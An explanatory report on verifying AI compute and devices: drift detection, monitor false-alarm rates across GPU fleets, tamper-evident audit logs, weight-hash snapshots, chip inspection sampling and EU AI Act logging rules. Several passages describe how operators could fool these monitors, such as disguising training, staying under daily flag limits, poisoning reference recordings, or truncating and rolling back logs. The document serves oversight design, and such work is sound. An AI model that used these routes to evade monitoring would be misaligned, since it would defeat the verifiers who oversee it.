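Makers of automated vehicles already define operating envelopes, which they call operational design domains. SAE International's standard J3016 defines these as the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and times of day. A manufacturer might restrict a system to motorways in daylight, below 60 kilometres per hour and without heavy rain. The car can easily check its speed and position, but it can test for "heavy rain" only after someone chooses a sensor, a threshold reading and a duration. Under the standard, a system that drives itself but relies on a human as backup has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain and ask the human to take over.

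An operational design domain mostly describes a car's surroundings, so a car can stay inside it and still drive badly, for example if a software update has made its braking worse.

A predetermined change control plan covers changes to the AI itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts these plans for medical devices, and its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer writes the plan before selling the device, and the FDA reviews it with the rest of the application. According to Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a plan must describe the modifications, provide a protocol for making them, and assess their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk, explains that the manufacturer can then make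 each covered change without a new marketing application.

For the tumour detector, such a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. Adding a second disease would fall outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to go back to the FDA. The plan is therefore an envelope for versions of the device, unlike an operational design domain, which covers the conditions in which a version may operate. A data-centre chip would need something like both, since both its firmware and its workload will change.

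### Listing what is forbidden or what is allowed

A verifier can define a condition on workloads by specifying either what is forbidden or what is expected. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes the first approach, using examples of training workloads to learn what to flag. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the second. The operator declares what work a GPU will do, the verifier records the GPU doing it, and the monitor flags anything that looks different from that recording.

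Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and collected 23.4 hours of readings. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, generating text or sitting idle. Kimpson used only recordings of this work to train an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how easily a data point can be separated from the others. The monitor split the readings into five-second windows and raised an alarm when the score was too high in three of five consecutive windows.

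On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had inserted between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy GPU is very uncertain. The experiment used only one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

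Listing what is allowed means the verifier needn't anticipate every way to disguise a workload. However, an alarm shows only that the workload is undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran ordinary non-AI computing that nobody had declared. The list also has to be complete. When prompt reading was left out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged every window of it. A treaty partner running a few fixed services could probably supply a complete list, but a cloud company that rents GPUs to thousands of customers probably could not.

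### Four kinds of drift

Drift can carry a system out of its envelope in four ways, which call for different tests.

| Kind of drift | Example | Test | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration | The operator installs old firmware | Compare hashes | Every legitimate update also changes the hash |
| Input | The hospital buys a new scanner | Two-sample distribution test | Mild shifts look like chance |
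| Workload | An inference cluster starts training | Classifier, or comparison with declared work | New disguises and unfamiliar legitimate jobs |
| Performance | The model misses more tumours | Sequential monitoring of errors | The device rarely receives the right answers |

One kind of drift can occur without the others. A new scanner may change the images without making the diagnoses worse. A new disease may produce shadows that look like familiar ones but mean something else, so the inputs look normal while diagnostic errors increase.

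Comparing hashes is the most clear-cut test for configuration drift, but it doesn't work for a device that keeps learning after its sale. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 70 works on learning in microcontrollers, the small computers in wearables and sensors. They note that nobody can validate a system that learns this way before deployment. A regulator could still approve a hash of the learning program, together with limits on what it may change, but would have to do so before anyone had seen the results.

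For input drift, a two-sample test compares a reference sample, collected at approval, with a recent one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one variable at a time. For each level of brightness b, let F(b) be the share of images darker than b. The test finds the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over b of |F_reference(b) − F_recent(b)|

With 10,000 reference images and 200 recent ones, D exceeds about 0.10 by chance only 5% of the time. With 1,000 recent images, that limit falls to about 0.045, so the test can detect smaller shifts, but collecting the sample takes five times as long. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also reports that, in practice, detection improves as the window grows.

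Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test detects differences too small to matter. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Hosahalli Prakash and colleagues (2026) therefore count a variable as shifted only if D exceeds 0.15, whatever the sample size. Their system raises a drift alarm only when at least 40% of the variables have shifted and two other tests agree. They accept slower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms.

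The choice of test also makes a large difference. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days in which nothing changed. The Population Stability Index, a common industry measure that compares how many records fall into each of ten bins, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, but on only 1.6 days with 200 records. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days and caught up to 90% of days with real drift. Maximum Mean Discrepancy raised equally few false alarms but detected almost no real drift under its default settings. Singh also says that correcting the thresholds for testing many variables at once reduced both false alarms and sensitivity, but the detailed tables list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction.

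### Performance drift without the right answers

After a tumour detector reports a probability, the patient may or may not have a biopsy. The result arrives weeks later in another computer system, if at all, so the device's own records don't distinguish a missed tumour from a healthy lung. Pavan and colleagues list the scarcity of labels, or correct answers, as one of the defining constraints on learning in small devices, and it constrains monitoring in the same way.

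*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A detector with immediate access to labels fired soon after the decline began, but when labels arrived a month late, it did not fire during the simulation. This last result is limited because the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the detector had received labels for just the first few. It would presumably have fired after several more weeks of bad predictions.

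Checking a model's accuracy against labels can also miss drift. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text, cites a medical study in which a dedicated drift detector caught a shift in the data caused by COVID-19 that overall accuracy did not reveal. A device that can monitor both accuracy and data drift should do both.

Where labels are missing, the monitor needs an error proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to rise when errors do, such as the share of low-confidence predictions, disagreement with a second model, or the share of findings that radiologists overturn. All of these can mislead. For example, radiologists who come to trust the device too much will overturn fewer findings, so the overturn rate will fall even though care is getting worse.

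### Adding up small changes: CUSUM

A lasting change in an error proxy may be too small to stand out in any single window. The CUSUM test (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the evidence from successive windows:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the proxy in window t, m is its normal level, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. S starts at zero and can't go below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

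Suppose radiologists normally overturn 2% of the tumour detector's findings, so m = 0.02. The monitor uses windows of 1,000 inputs, with k = 0.015 and h = 0.05. If the rate rises to 5%, each window adds an average of 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.015 to S. S then averages 0.045 after three windows and 0.060 after four, so the alarm comes on average in about the fourth window, though chance variation can trigger it in the third. At 100 inputs a day, four windows take 40 days.

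If the rate rises only to 3%, each window adds 0.03 − 0.02 − 0.015 = −0.005 on average, so S keeps falling back to zero. The change usually goes undetected however long it lasts, even though the error proxy has risen by half.

Designers often set k to half the rise they want to catch, so a rise of three percentage points gives k = 0.015. With k = 0.005, the monitor would catch the rise to 3% after about 11 windows. False alarms from chance alone would still be extremely rare, but a real proxy also moves for ordinary reasons. If the hospital hires a stricter radiologist and the rate stays at 3% for a few months, the more sensitive monitor will report a fault in a device that hasn't changed. Raising h instead reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) centres on this trade-off.

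CUSUM suits small devices because it stores only one running number, but its settings still have to fit the data. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) tried three classical detectors, including the Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on the errors of a model that forecasts demand for cloud computing. None of them raised an alarm in any of four drift scenarios. *AdaptLSTM* attributes this to applying classification-oriented detectors to a stream of numerical forecasting errors.

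### Detectors on small devices

The microcontrollers in wearables and low-power medical devices typically have between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes of memory, according to *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (2026). Drift detectors can fit within that range. *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (2022) demonstrated both drift detection and model retraining on a Raspberry Pi Pico with 264 kilobytes. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a network intrusion detector that adapts to drift, uses about 46 kilobytes (230 while training) and takes at most 2.3 microseconds per sample. Slower methods may also be acceptable if the drift itself takes hours or months. The slowest detector in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) took 18.5 seconds.

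How much these detectors miss is a more serious problem than whether they fit. The best evidence comes from *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), which describes a monitor built in a reprogrammable chip. The monitor checks eight numbers for every image that a model classifies: the average and spread of the input, three measures of activity inside the model, and three of its confidence. The envelope is a permitted range for each number, set separately for each of ten classes of image, such as "cat" or "lorry". Sateesan and Dushku allowed 1% of normal images to fall outside the envelope and divided that 1% equally across both ends of all eight ranges, so each range runs from the 0.0625th to the 99.9375th percentile of normal behaviour.

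The stored limits take up 5,760 bits, less than a kilobyte, and the chip reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds. That time excludes calculating the eight numbers, which the prototype did in software. The false-alarm rate on normal images was 1.03%.

Sateesan and Dushku then flipped random bits in the model's weights, as faulty memory or an attacker might. With the weights stored as 32-bit numbers, ten of the 18 corrupted models lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy. The monitor detected this severe drift without any labels, flagging 66.5–100% of those models' classifications. The other eight models lost essentially no accuracy, and the monitor flagged their classifications no more often than a healthy model's.

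The monitor was much worse at detecting input drift. When the model, trained on animals and vehicles, received photographs of house numbers, the monitor flagged only 13.6% of them. It flagged 76.2% of images with severely altered contrast, which directly changes one of the eight numbers, but only 15.3% of very foggy images and less than 6% of images with any other type of distortion. A more elaborate statistical detector was barely better at flagging house numbers when it had 232 numbers to work with instead of eight. By these measures, house numbers look much like the normal images that the model finds difficult.

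Al Shehri (2026), in *Beyond Model-Centric AI*, found a similar boundary with an embedded gate, a program that checks each output before the system releases it. The underlying model looked for credit-card fraud. The gate mainly scored how unusual each transaction was, how confident the model was, and how many of the inputs lay within the range of the training data. Al Shehri created shifted transactions by multiplying their values by a factor and adding noise, and sent 100 at each level through the gate:

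| Factor | Shifted transactions stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 99% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 1.25 | 1% |

The 99% figure is not very impressive on its own, since values eight times their normal size are easy to spot. The gate stopped only 16 of 38 wrong outputs. It ran as ordinary server software on one dataset, with no hardware protection, and Al Shehri assumed that the components feeding it would not send it falsified data. The checks added 3.7 milliseconds on average, but with 64 simultaneous requests, the slowest 1% took more than 800 milliseconds.

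Al Shehri's automatic tuning gave no weight to provenance, the record of which model and configuration had produced an output, because missing records didn't predict costly errors in the test. A regulator might require those records anyway, so Al Shehri suggests setting a minimum weight for such checks or making them mandatory.

### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one chip can overwhelm the verifier of a large fleet. There are 2,880 periods of 30 seconds in a day. If 100,000 GPUs all comply, Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% gives:

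100,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 8.8 million flagged windows a day

The classifier was more accurate on most individual data-centre models, but even a rate of 0.1% would produce 288,000 flags a day. If Kimpson's one alarm in 8.8 hours were typical, the same fleet would produce about 270,000 alarms a day.

Real breaches would also be hard to find among the false flags. If 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs secretly trained all day, and the classifier caught 98.9% of their windows, it would produce about 2.8 million correct flags and 8.7 million false ones, so about three in four flags would be false.

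Pooling evidence over time helps enormously if the errors are independent. Sateesan and Dushku give a formula for requiring two flags in three consecutive windows. If each window has a probability p of a false flag, the probability of a false alarm is:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.0306, P is about 0.28%. They also consider requiring four flags in six. The table shows the results of applying these rules to the compliant fleet, with the day divided into separate blocks.

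| Rule for an alarm | False alarms per day, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- |
| Any flagged window | 8.8 million |
| At least 2 of 3 windows | 264,000 |
| At least 4 of 6 windows | 600 |
| More than 150 of a day's 2,880 windows | Practically none |

The last rule is the one in the accelerator's envelope above. A compliant GPU would average 88 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 9, so it would almost never pass 150 by chance. However, a cheating operator could train on each GPU for about half an hour a day before it typically reached the limit. On 100,000 H100s at 50% utilisation, that is enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three and a half months. The verifier can close most of this gap by also pooling flags across chips, because the fleet's average would rise from 88 to 150 flags per GPU per day, which chance can't explain.

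In practice the errors won't be independent, because a legitimate job that resembles training will probably resemble it all day. In the extreme case, the classifier flags 3.06% of the GPUs in every window and the rest in none. The total is still 8.8 million flagged windows, but 3,060 compliant GPUs break every rule in the table every day, and observing them for longer won't clear them. Sateesan and Dushku therefore say that anyone choosing such a rule should test it on ordered sequences of normal operation.

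Missed detections can cluster in the same way. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter that checks for the regular rhythm of training, roughly one cycle a second. The best disguise they found hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Pooling observations over a day raised detection to at least 87% of disguised runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of compliant ones. But a day contains 288 five-minute observations, and if each had an independent 27% chance of exposing the operator, almost no run would escape. The escape of up to 13% suggests that some runs were hard to detect all day.

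More readings from the same sensor won't remove an error they all share, so the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. It might check the flagged GPUs against network traffic or the operator's job records, or add a misclassified job to the list of permitted work.

### Who may revise the envelope

An envelope that never changes will eventually produce false alarms or miss real breaches. Weiß and colleagues saw this in an automated valet parking testbed, where a monitor tracked the processor and memory use of seven services. A legitimate software update lowered the monitor's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.69 to 0.52, and retraining raised it to 0.65. Al Shehri saw a similar problem after applying settings tuned on a sample of 20,000 transactions to the full dataset. The gate's interception rate fell to 40%, and the gate sent about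 2,825 requests for extra treatment.

In the parking system, a human operator decides when to retrain the monitor. That is sensible when the operator wants to find faults, but an operator with something to hide could retrain the monitor to accept it. The FDA's approach is safer because the regulator approves the permitted changes in advance. The equivalent for data-centre chips would be a monitor that lets the operator propose a new envelope, accepts it only with the verifier's digital signature, and keeps the old version in its log.

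The verifier must also control the recordings used to revise the envelope. When Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the monitor's threshold, detection of the best-hidden training run fell to zero, with no extra alarms on declared work to warn the verifier. A test with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The recordings should also span several sessions, because a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

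A monitor that revises its own baseline creates a slower version of the same problem. Suppose the tumour detector's monitor sets m to the average overturn rate of the previous 30 days, and the true rate climbs from 2% to 5% over 60 days, by 0.05 percentage points a day. The moving average lags the true rate by about 0.8 points, which is less than the allowance k of 1.5 points, so S stays near zero and the monitor never raises an alarm. With a baseline fixed at 2% and one window a day, the monitor would raise an alarm on about day 44, when the rate had reached 4.2%.

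*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) describes a compromise for an industrial process, in which the baseline moves only after the system has detected drift and finished updating its model. This keeps the baseline from shifting gradually with the data, but each update still makes the new conditions normal without anyone's approval. A compliance monitor could keep a working baseline for daily use and the approved one for comparison, and report to the verifier when the working baseline has moved too far from the approved one.

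## What would the audit log contain, and how is it protected?

The audit log records the monitor's measurements, decisions and actions. An inspector who asks in June why a GPU slowed itself down in March needs to know the reading, the version of the envelope in force that day and which firmware took the measurement. The inspector also needs some assurance that nobody has edited these records since.

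### A sample entry

A monitor might log the earlier example, in which 90 gigabytes left a pod in a minute, like this:

| Field | Example | What it tells the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device identity | GPU 48213 | Which chip took the reading |
| Counter value | 1,204,577 | Whether any entries are missing |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:07:00 UTC | When the minute ended |
| Firmware hash | 9c1f…e2 | Which monitoring program was running |
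| Model hash | 47ab…03 | Which model the chip had loaded |
| Envelope version | 12 | Which limits applied |
| Measurement | 90 GB out of the pod in 60 seconds | The evidence itself |
| Decision | Breach: 1.5 GB/s against a limit of 1 | How the monitor judged it |
| Action | Reported, link throttled | What the monitor did |
| Hash of the previous entry | b05d…7a | Where the entry belongs in the sequence |
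| Signature | 64 bytes | That this chip wrote the entry |

A verifier who has the measurement and the envelope version can repeat the comparison instead of trusting the decision. During a training run, the weights change at every step, so the model hash field could hold the hash from the start of the job.

Kao (2026) argues in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that every log entry should be the same size, because length alone can reveal what happened. In a hospital's log, for example, a larger entry may correspond to a medical image. Kao's entries replace every field with a fixed-length hash, which also hides the contents from whoever stores the log. But a verifier can't check a hash against a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, so the operator would also have to supply the original reading.

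Hashing is also a poor way to hide a field with few possible values. If the field can only be "training" or "not training", anyone can hash both and see which one matches. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in a similar design.

### Regular readings and one-off events

Most entries would be periodic readings, which the monitor writes on a schedule, so a missing one is obvious. Software updates, manual overrides, shutdowns and changes to the envelope have no schedule, so the verifier can't detect a missing entry for one of them from timing alone.

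Periodic readings can expose some unrecorded events. If an operator installs new firmware without logging it, the next reading will contain a different firmware hash. A shutdown leaves a gap in the readings, even if the power is cut before the monitor can log it. The monitor can also log the restart. An override may leave no such trace, so the monitor should record who ordered it and why before letting it take effect.

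After an incident, investigators may need much more than these fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, records of the tools an AI agent used, and the contents of the accelerator's memory. The evidence closest to the incident, such as the text the model was processing, often exists only briefly, and few systems save it. A monitor could keep a short, detailed record in memory and save it only after a breach, which would limit storage and the loss of privacy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also note that a provider's silent update can prevent investigators from reproducing what a model did, and they list attestation of the model's version as an open problem. A signed model hash in every log entry would help investigators identify the version.

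### Making alterations visible

A hash chain makes each entry depend on all the entries before it. Kao writes the rule as:

ℓ(j) = H(ℓ(j−1) ‖ e(j))

Here e(j) is entry number j, ℓ(j) is the chain value after that entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from zero.

This example replaces the hash with a toy rule that can be calculated by hand: multiply the previous value by 37, add the new reading, and keep the last three digits. Three entries record traffic of 0.8, 1.5 and 0.9 gigabytes per second, shown in the table as 8, 15 and 9. The operator wants to hide the breach in the second entry by changing 15 to 9.

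| Entry | Original reading | Original chain value | Altered reading | New chain value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 008 | 8 | 008 |
| 2 | 15 | 311 | 9 | 305 |
| 3 | 9 | 516 | 9 | 294 |

If the operator changes only the reading, entry 2 no longer matches its chain value of 311. If they correct that value to 305, entry 3 no longer matches 516. They can hide the change within the log only by recalculating every later value, but then the chain ends in 294, and a verifier who wrote down 516 at the time will notice. An operator could easily find other readings that make the chain end in 516 under the toy rule, but Kao proves that, with a real hash function, two different sequences can share a final value only if someone has found two inputs with the same hash.

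The verifier has to keep that final value somewhere the operator can't reach. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes biosecurity screening for AI agents, acknowledges that anyone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the log and recompute the chain. They can also cut off the latest entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. The verifier therefore needs the number of entries as well as the final value. Signatures stop an operator who lacks the chip's key from rewriting entries, but not from deleting the most recent ones.

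**Forward-secure keys** limit the damage if someone steals the signing key. In the simplest version, the monitor authenticates each hour's entries with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and erases the old one. Hashing can't be reversed, so a thief who extracts one hour's key can't forge or alter earlier entries without detection, a property *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) calls forward integrity. The thief can still write false entries from that hour onwards.

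A **monotonic counter** is a number stored in hardware that can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Each log entry takes the next number, so deleting an entry leaves a gap. The counter also exposes a rollback, in which the operator replaces the log with an older copy. For example, the old copy might end at entry 1,204,000 while the chip's counter stands at 1,204,577. Beshane's design runs in software without such a counter and does not protect against rollback.

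**Secure clocks** expose backdated entries and false rates. If an operator doubled the speed of the chip's clock, the monitor would spread the 90 gigabytes over 120 seconds and record a harmless-looking 0.75 gigabytes per second. A verifier can partly check the clock by sending the chip a fresh random number to include in its next entry. The chip must have written that entry after the verifier sent the number and before it received the entry.

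**Merkle trees** let a verifier check one entry without seeing the rest. The monitor hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier at the end of each day. If the operator later replaces an entry, the new one won't produce that root. A day of one-second readings contains 86,400 entries, but the proof for any one entry needs only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. In Beshane's tests, building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took about four millionths of a second.

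An operator with control of the signing key could also keep two valid logs and show a different one to each verifier. Verifiers have to compare what they were shown to catch this, and *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) describes auditors doing so by comparing the final values of their chains. A log is not enough if the company under investigation both runs it and vouches for it. Amazon's cloud logging service, for example, can check whether its logs are intact, but *Agent Flight Recorder* points out that the checks depend on trusting Amazon, so they fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

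### Events that never reach the log

All these methods protect entries only after the monitor has created them. If the monitor never records an event, the chain will still be valid without it. The monitor could miss an event if data took a route without a meter, a job ran on a chip without a monitor, or a program bypassed the function that writes the log.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, distinguish integrity from coverage. They cite a company that regularly hashed the pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the company's software had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its own limit. Those 74 hashes were correct, and the company could have signed them and had them witnessed, but they covered only the beginning of each page.

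Their remedy is to state with every important record whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. For a GPU cluster, the operator might state that the log covers 7,992 of 8,000 GPUs for the full day and that the other eight were away for repair. The operator could lie about this too, but a specific statement gives an inspector something to check.

Running totals would reveal some omissions. Suppose each entry includes the number of operations the chip has performed since it left the factory, and this total rises by 1.8 × 10¹⁸ between two neighbouring entries. An H100 running at 50% utilisation would take about an hour to do that much work, so if the entries are dated a minute apart, the record is wrong. This check works only if the operation counter keeps running while the logging program is off, which is a reason to build the counter into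 the chip itself.

### When an entry counts as saved

A system can also lose log entries without any tampering. If a monitor approves an action and writes the log entry afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves no record of an action that has already happened.

Beshane built a software prototype to measure the overhead of avoiding this. It checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision, and returns a signed receipt with the entry's sequence number and a field showing whether the entry is durable. In buffered mode, the prototype hands the entry to the operating system and immediately returns a receipt marked as not yet durable. In the two synchronised modes, it waits until the computer reports that the entry has reached permanent storage before issuing a receipt marked as durable.

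On an Apple laptop-class processor with four parallel workers, waiting for synchronisation raised the median request time from 0.14 milliseconds in buffered mode to 16 milliseconds, and cut the number of requests per second from about 27,000 to about 240. Extra workers didn't help, because entries have to go into the log one at a time to keep their order. With eight workers, the median request time doubled to 32 milliseconds.

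This delay hardly matters for a chip that logs one reading a second. A service that answers thousands of requests a second would have to save entries in batches, and either hold each answer until its batch was saved or accept that a crash could lose a few entries. Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. That seems right for a data-centre chip, but a medical device that stopped working whenever its storage failed could be more dangerous than one with an incomplete log.

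A durable entry in this sense survives a crash, but it may be on the operator's own disk. The receipt gives some protection because anyone who keeps one can later demand the matching entry. However, the prototype can't detect an operator who replaces the code, keys and logs together, and it doesn't prove that the AI model did what the entry describes. Against an adversarial operator, an entry should count as saved only when it is in memory that the operator can't write to, or when the verifier has confirmed receiving a copy.

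### How much storage a log needs

Telemetry takes up little space. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings a second, and if each takes 4 bytes, one GPU produces:

9 × 4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 million bytes a day, or 3.1 MB

A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce 311 GB a day, or about 57 terabytes in six months. A large data centre could easily store this.

The protection can take up more space than the readings. With 32-byte hashes and a 64-byte signature, everything in the sample entry except the measurement takes about 200 bytes. If the monitor signed a full entry every second, each GPU would produce about 20 MB of log data a day. Putting a minute of readings into each signed entry would cut this to about 3.4 MB, but a crash could lose up to a minute of evidence.

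One copy of the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, which is more than six days of readings from the whole fleet. A hash of those weights takes up 32 bytes. Saving a full copy every hour during a 90-day training run would take 4.3 petabytes, not counting the optimiser's working data, which an auditor would also need to repeat the training.

### Logging hashes of model weights

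Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a log that takes advantage of this difference in size. "Chinchilla" is a language model from 2022. The aim is to let an inspector find out what a chip was training without storing the model on the chip or showing it to the inspector. The process has five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard, the part of the model's weights in its memory, to the operator's storage. It logs a hash of the shard either in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or on a server the verifier trusts. In the second case, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.
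2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights at intervals). The verifier receives only hashes of it.
3. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them, checking their serial numbers, their logs and any signs of tampering.
4. For each hash in those logs, the operator has to produce the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it. This happens on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
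5. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint. If the transcript seems genuine, the verifier can examine whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments, or the operator could load fake weights just before each one. The match in step 5 can only be approximate, because small variations in the hardware make two runs of the same training diverge.

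That tolerance is also the weakest point in the design. Step 5 adapts proof of learning, an earlier technique for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's problem is harder, because a cheating operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training itself. One defence is for the firmware to log a hash of the settings and data before training begins, when nobody can know the weights at the next snapshot. This doesn't obviously extend to reinforcement learning, which developers use far more now than in 2023, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

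The operator may also need a lot of storage. Shavit assumes that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. For 100,000 chips, the verifier would receive 10,000 hashes a day, or 320 kilobytes. If each shard takes up 20 GB, the operator would have to store the checkpoints plus 200 terabytes of shards a day, keeping the shards until the verifier had finished with them.

Later work has supplied some of the missing parts. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would have exempted some chips from logging until someone found one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier partly solves this problem. Nvidia's multi-GPU isolation could protect a logging program across more of a cluster. However, even on-chip metering, which is arguably simpler than finding and hashing the right part of a chip's memory, still needed research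 when Ansari surveyed the field.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of an operator's chips hold evidence of a violation, and the verifier inspects n chips at random. Each inspection misses with probability 1 − f, so the probability of finding at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips hold evidence, inspecting 300 chips finds some with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is true whether the operator has 30,000 chips or 3 million. If only 0.1% hold evidence, inspecting 300 chips finds some just 26% of the time, and the verifier needs to inspect about 3,000 to reach 95%.

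The verifier has to choose the chips at random. Inspecting all eight GPUs in each of 38 servers also covers about 300 chips, but if a cheating operator uses whole servers, the eight chips in a server will all hold evidence or all be clean. The verifier then has only 38 independent checks, and the chance of success falls to 32%. Chips that the verifier doesn't know about can't be sampled, so Shavit also wants a register of who owns every chip, starting at the factory.

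Chips log snapshots at random times, so some chips in a forbidden run will have none. This makes little difference, because a chip that averages one snapshot every ten days has a 95% chance of logging at least one in 30 days. Snapshots from early in a run are no evidence that it broke a limit on computation, because the operator could legally have stopped at that point. Shavit's calculations therefore cover only runs at least twice as large as the limit.

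Shavit calculates that a verifier enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ operations on an operator with 100,000 H100s would need 771 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. With 10 million H100s, the number rises to 77,200, because a run of the same size would occupy a much smaller share of the chips. Shavit also calculates that a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

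### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and AI that employers use to select staff. It doesn't require a data-centre chip to log training runs. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer, the organisation using the system.

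The Act specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify which data other systems must record, and suggests drift detection as one way to support monitoring after sale.

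Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, and Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for their logs, as FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026) explains. Six months would be short for the tumour detector, since a missed tumour may come to light years after the scan. A regulator could argue that a suitable period for such a device is much longer.

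These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package to simplify digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. For AI in machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead directs the Commission to write equivalent requirements, including those of the Act's Article 19, into the machinery rules.

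Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but does not expressly require the logs to be tamper-evident. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes tamper-evident logs in its list of compliance checks, but that item comes from a professional auditing manual. The Act's separate cybersecurity article might cover some attacks on logs, but it mainly concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. A provider could plausibly comply with Article 12 by keeping an ordinary log file that its own administrators can edit.

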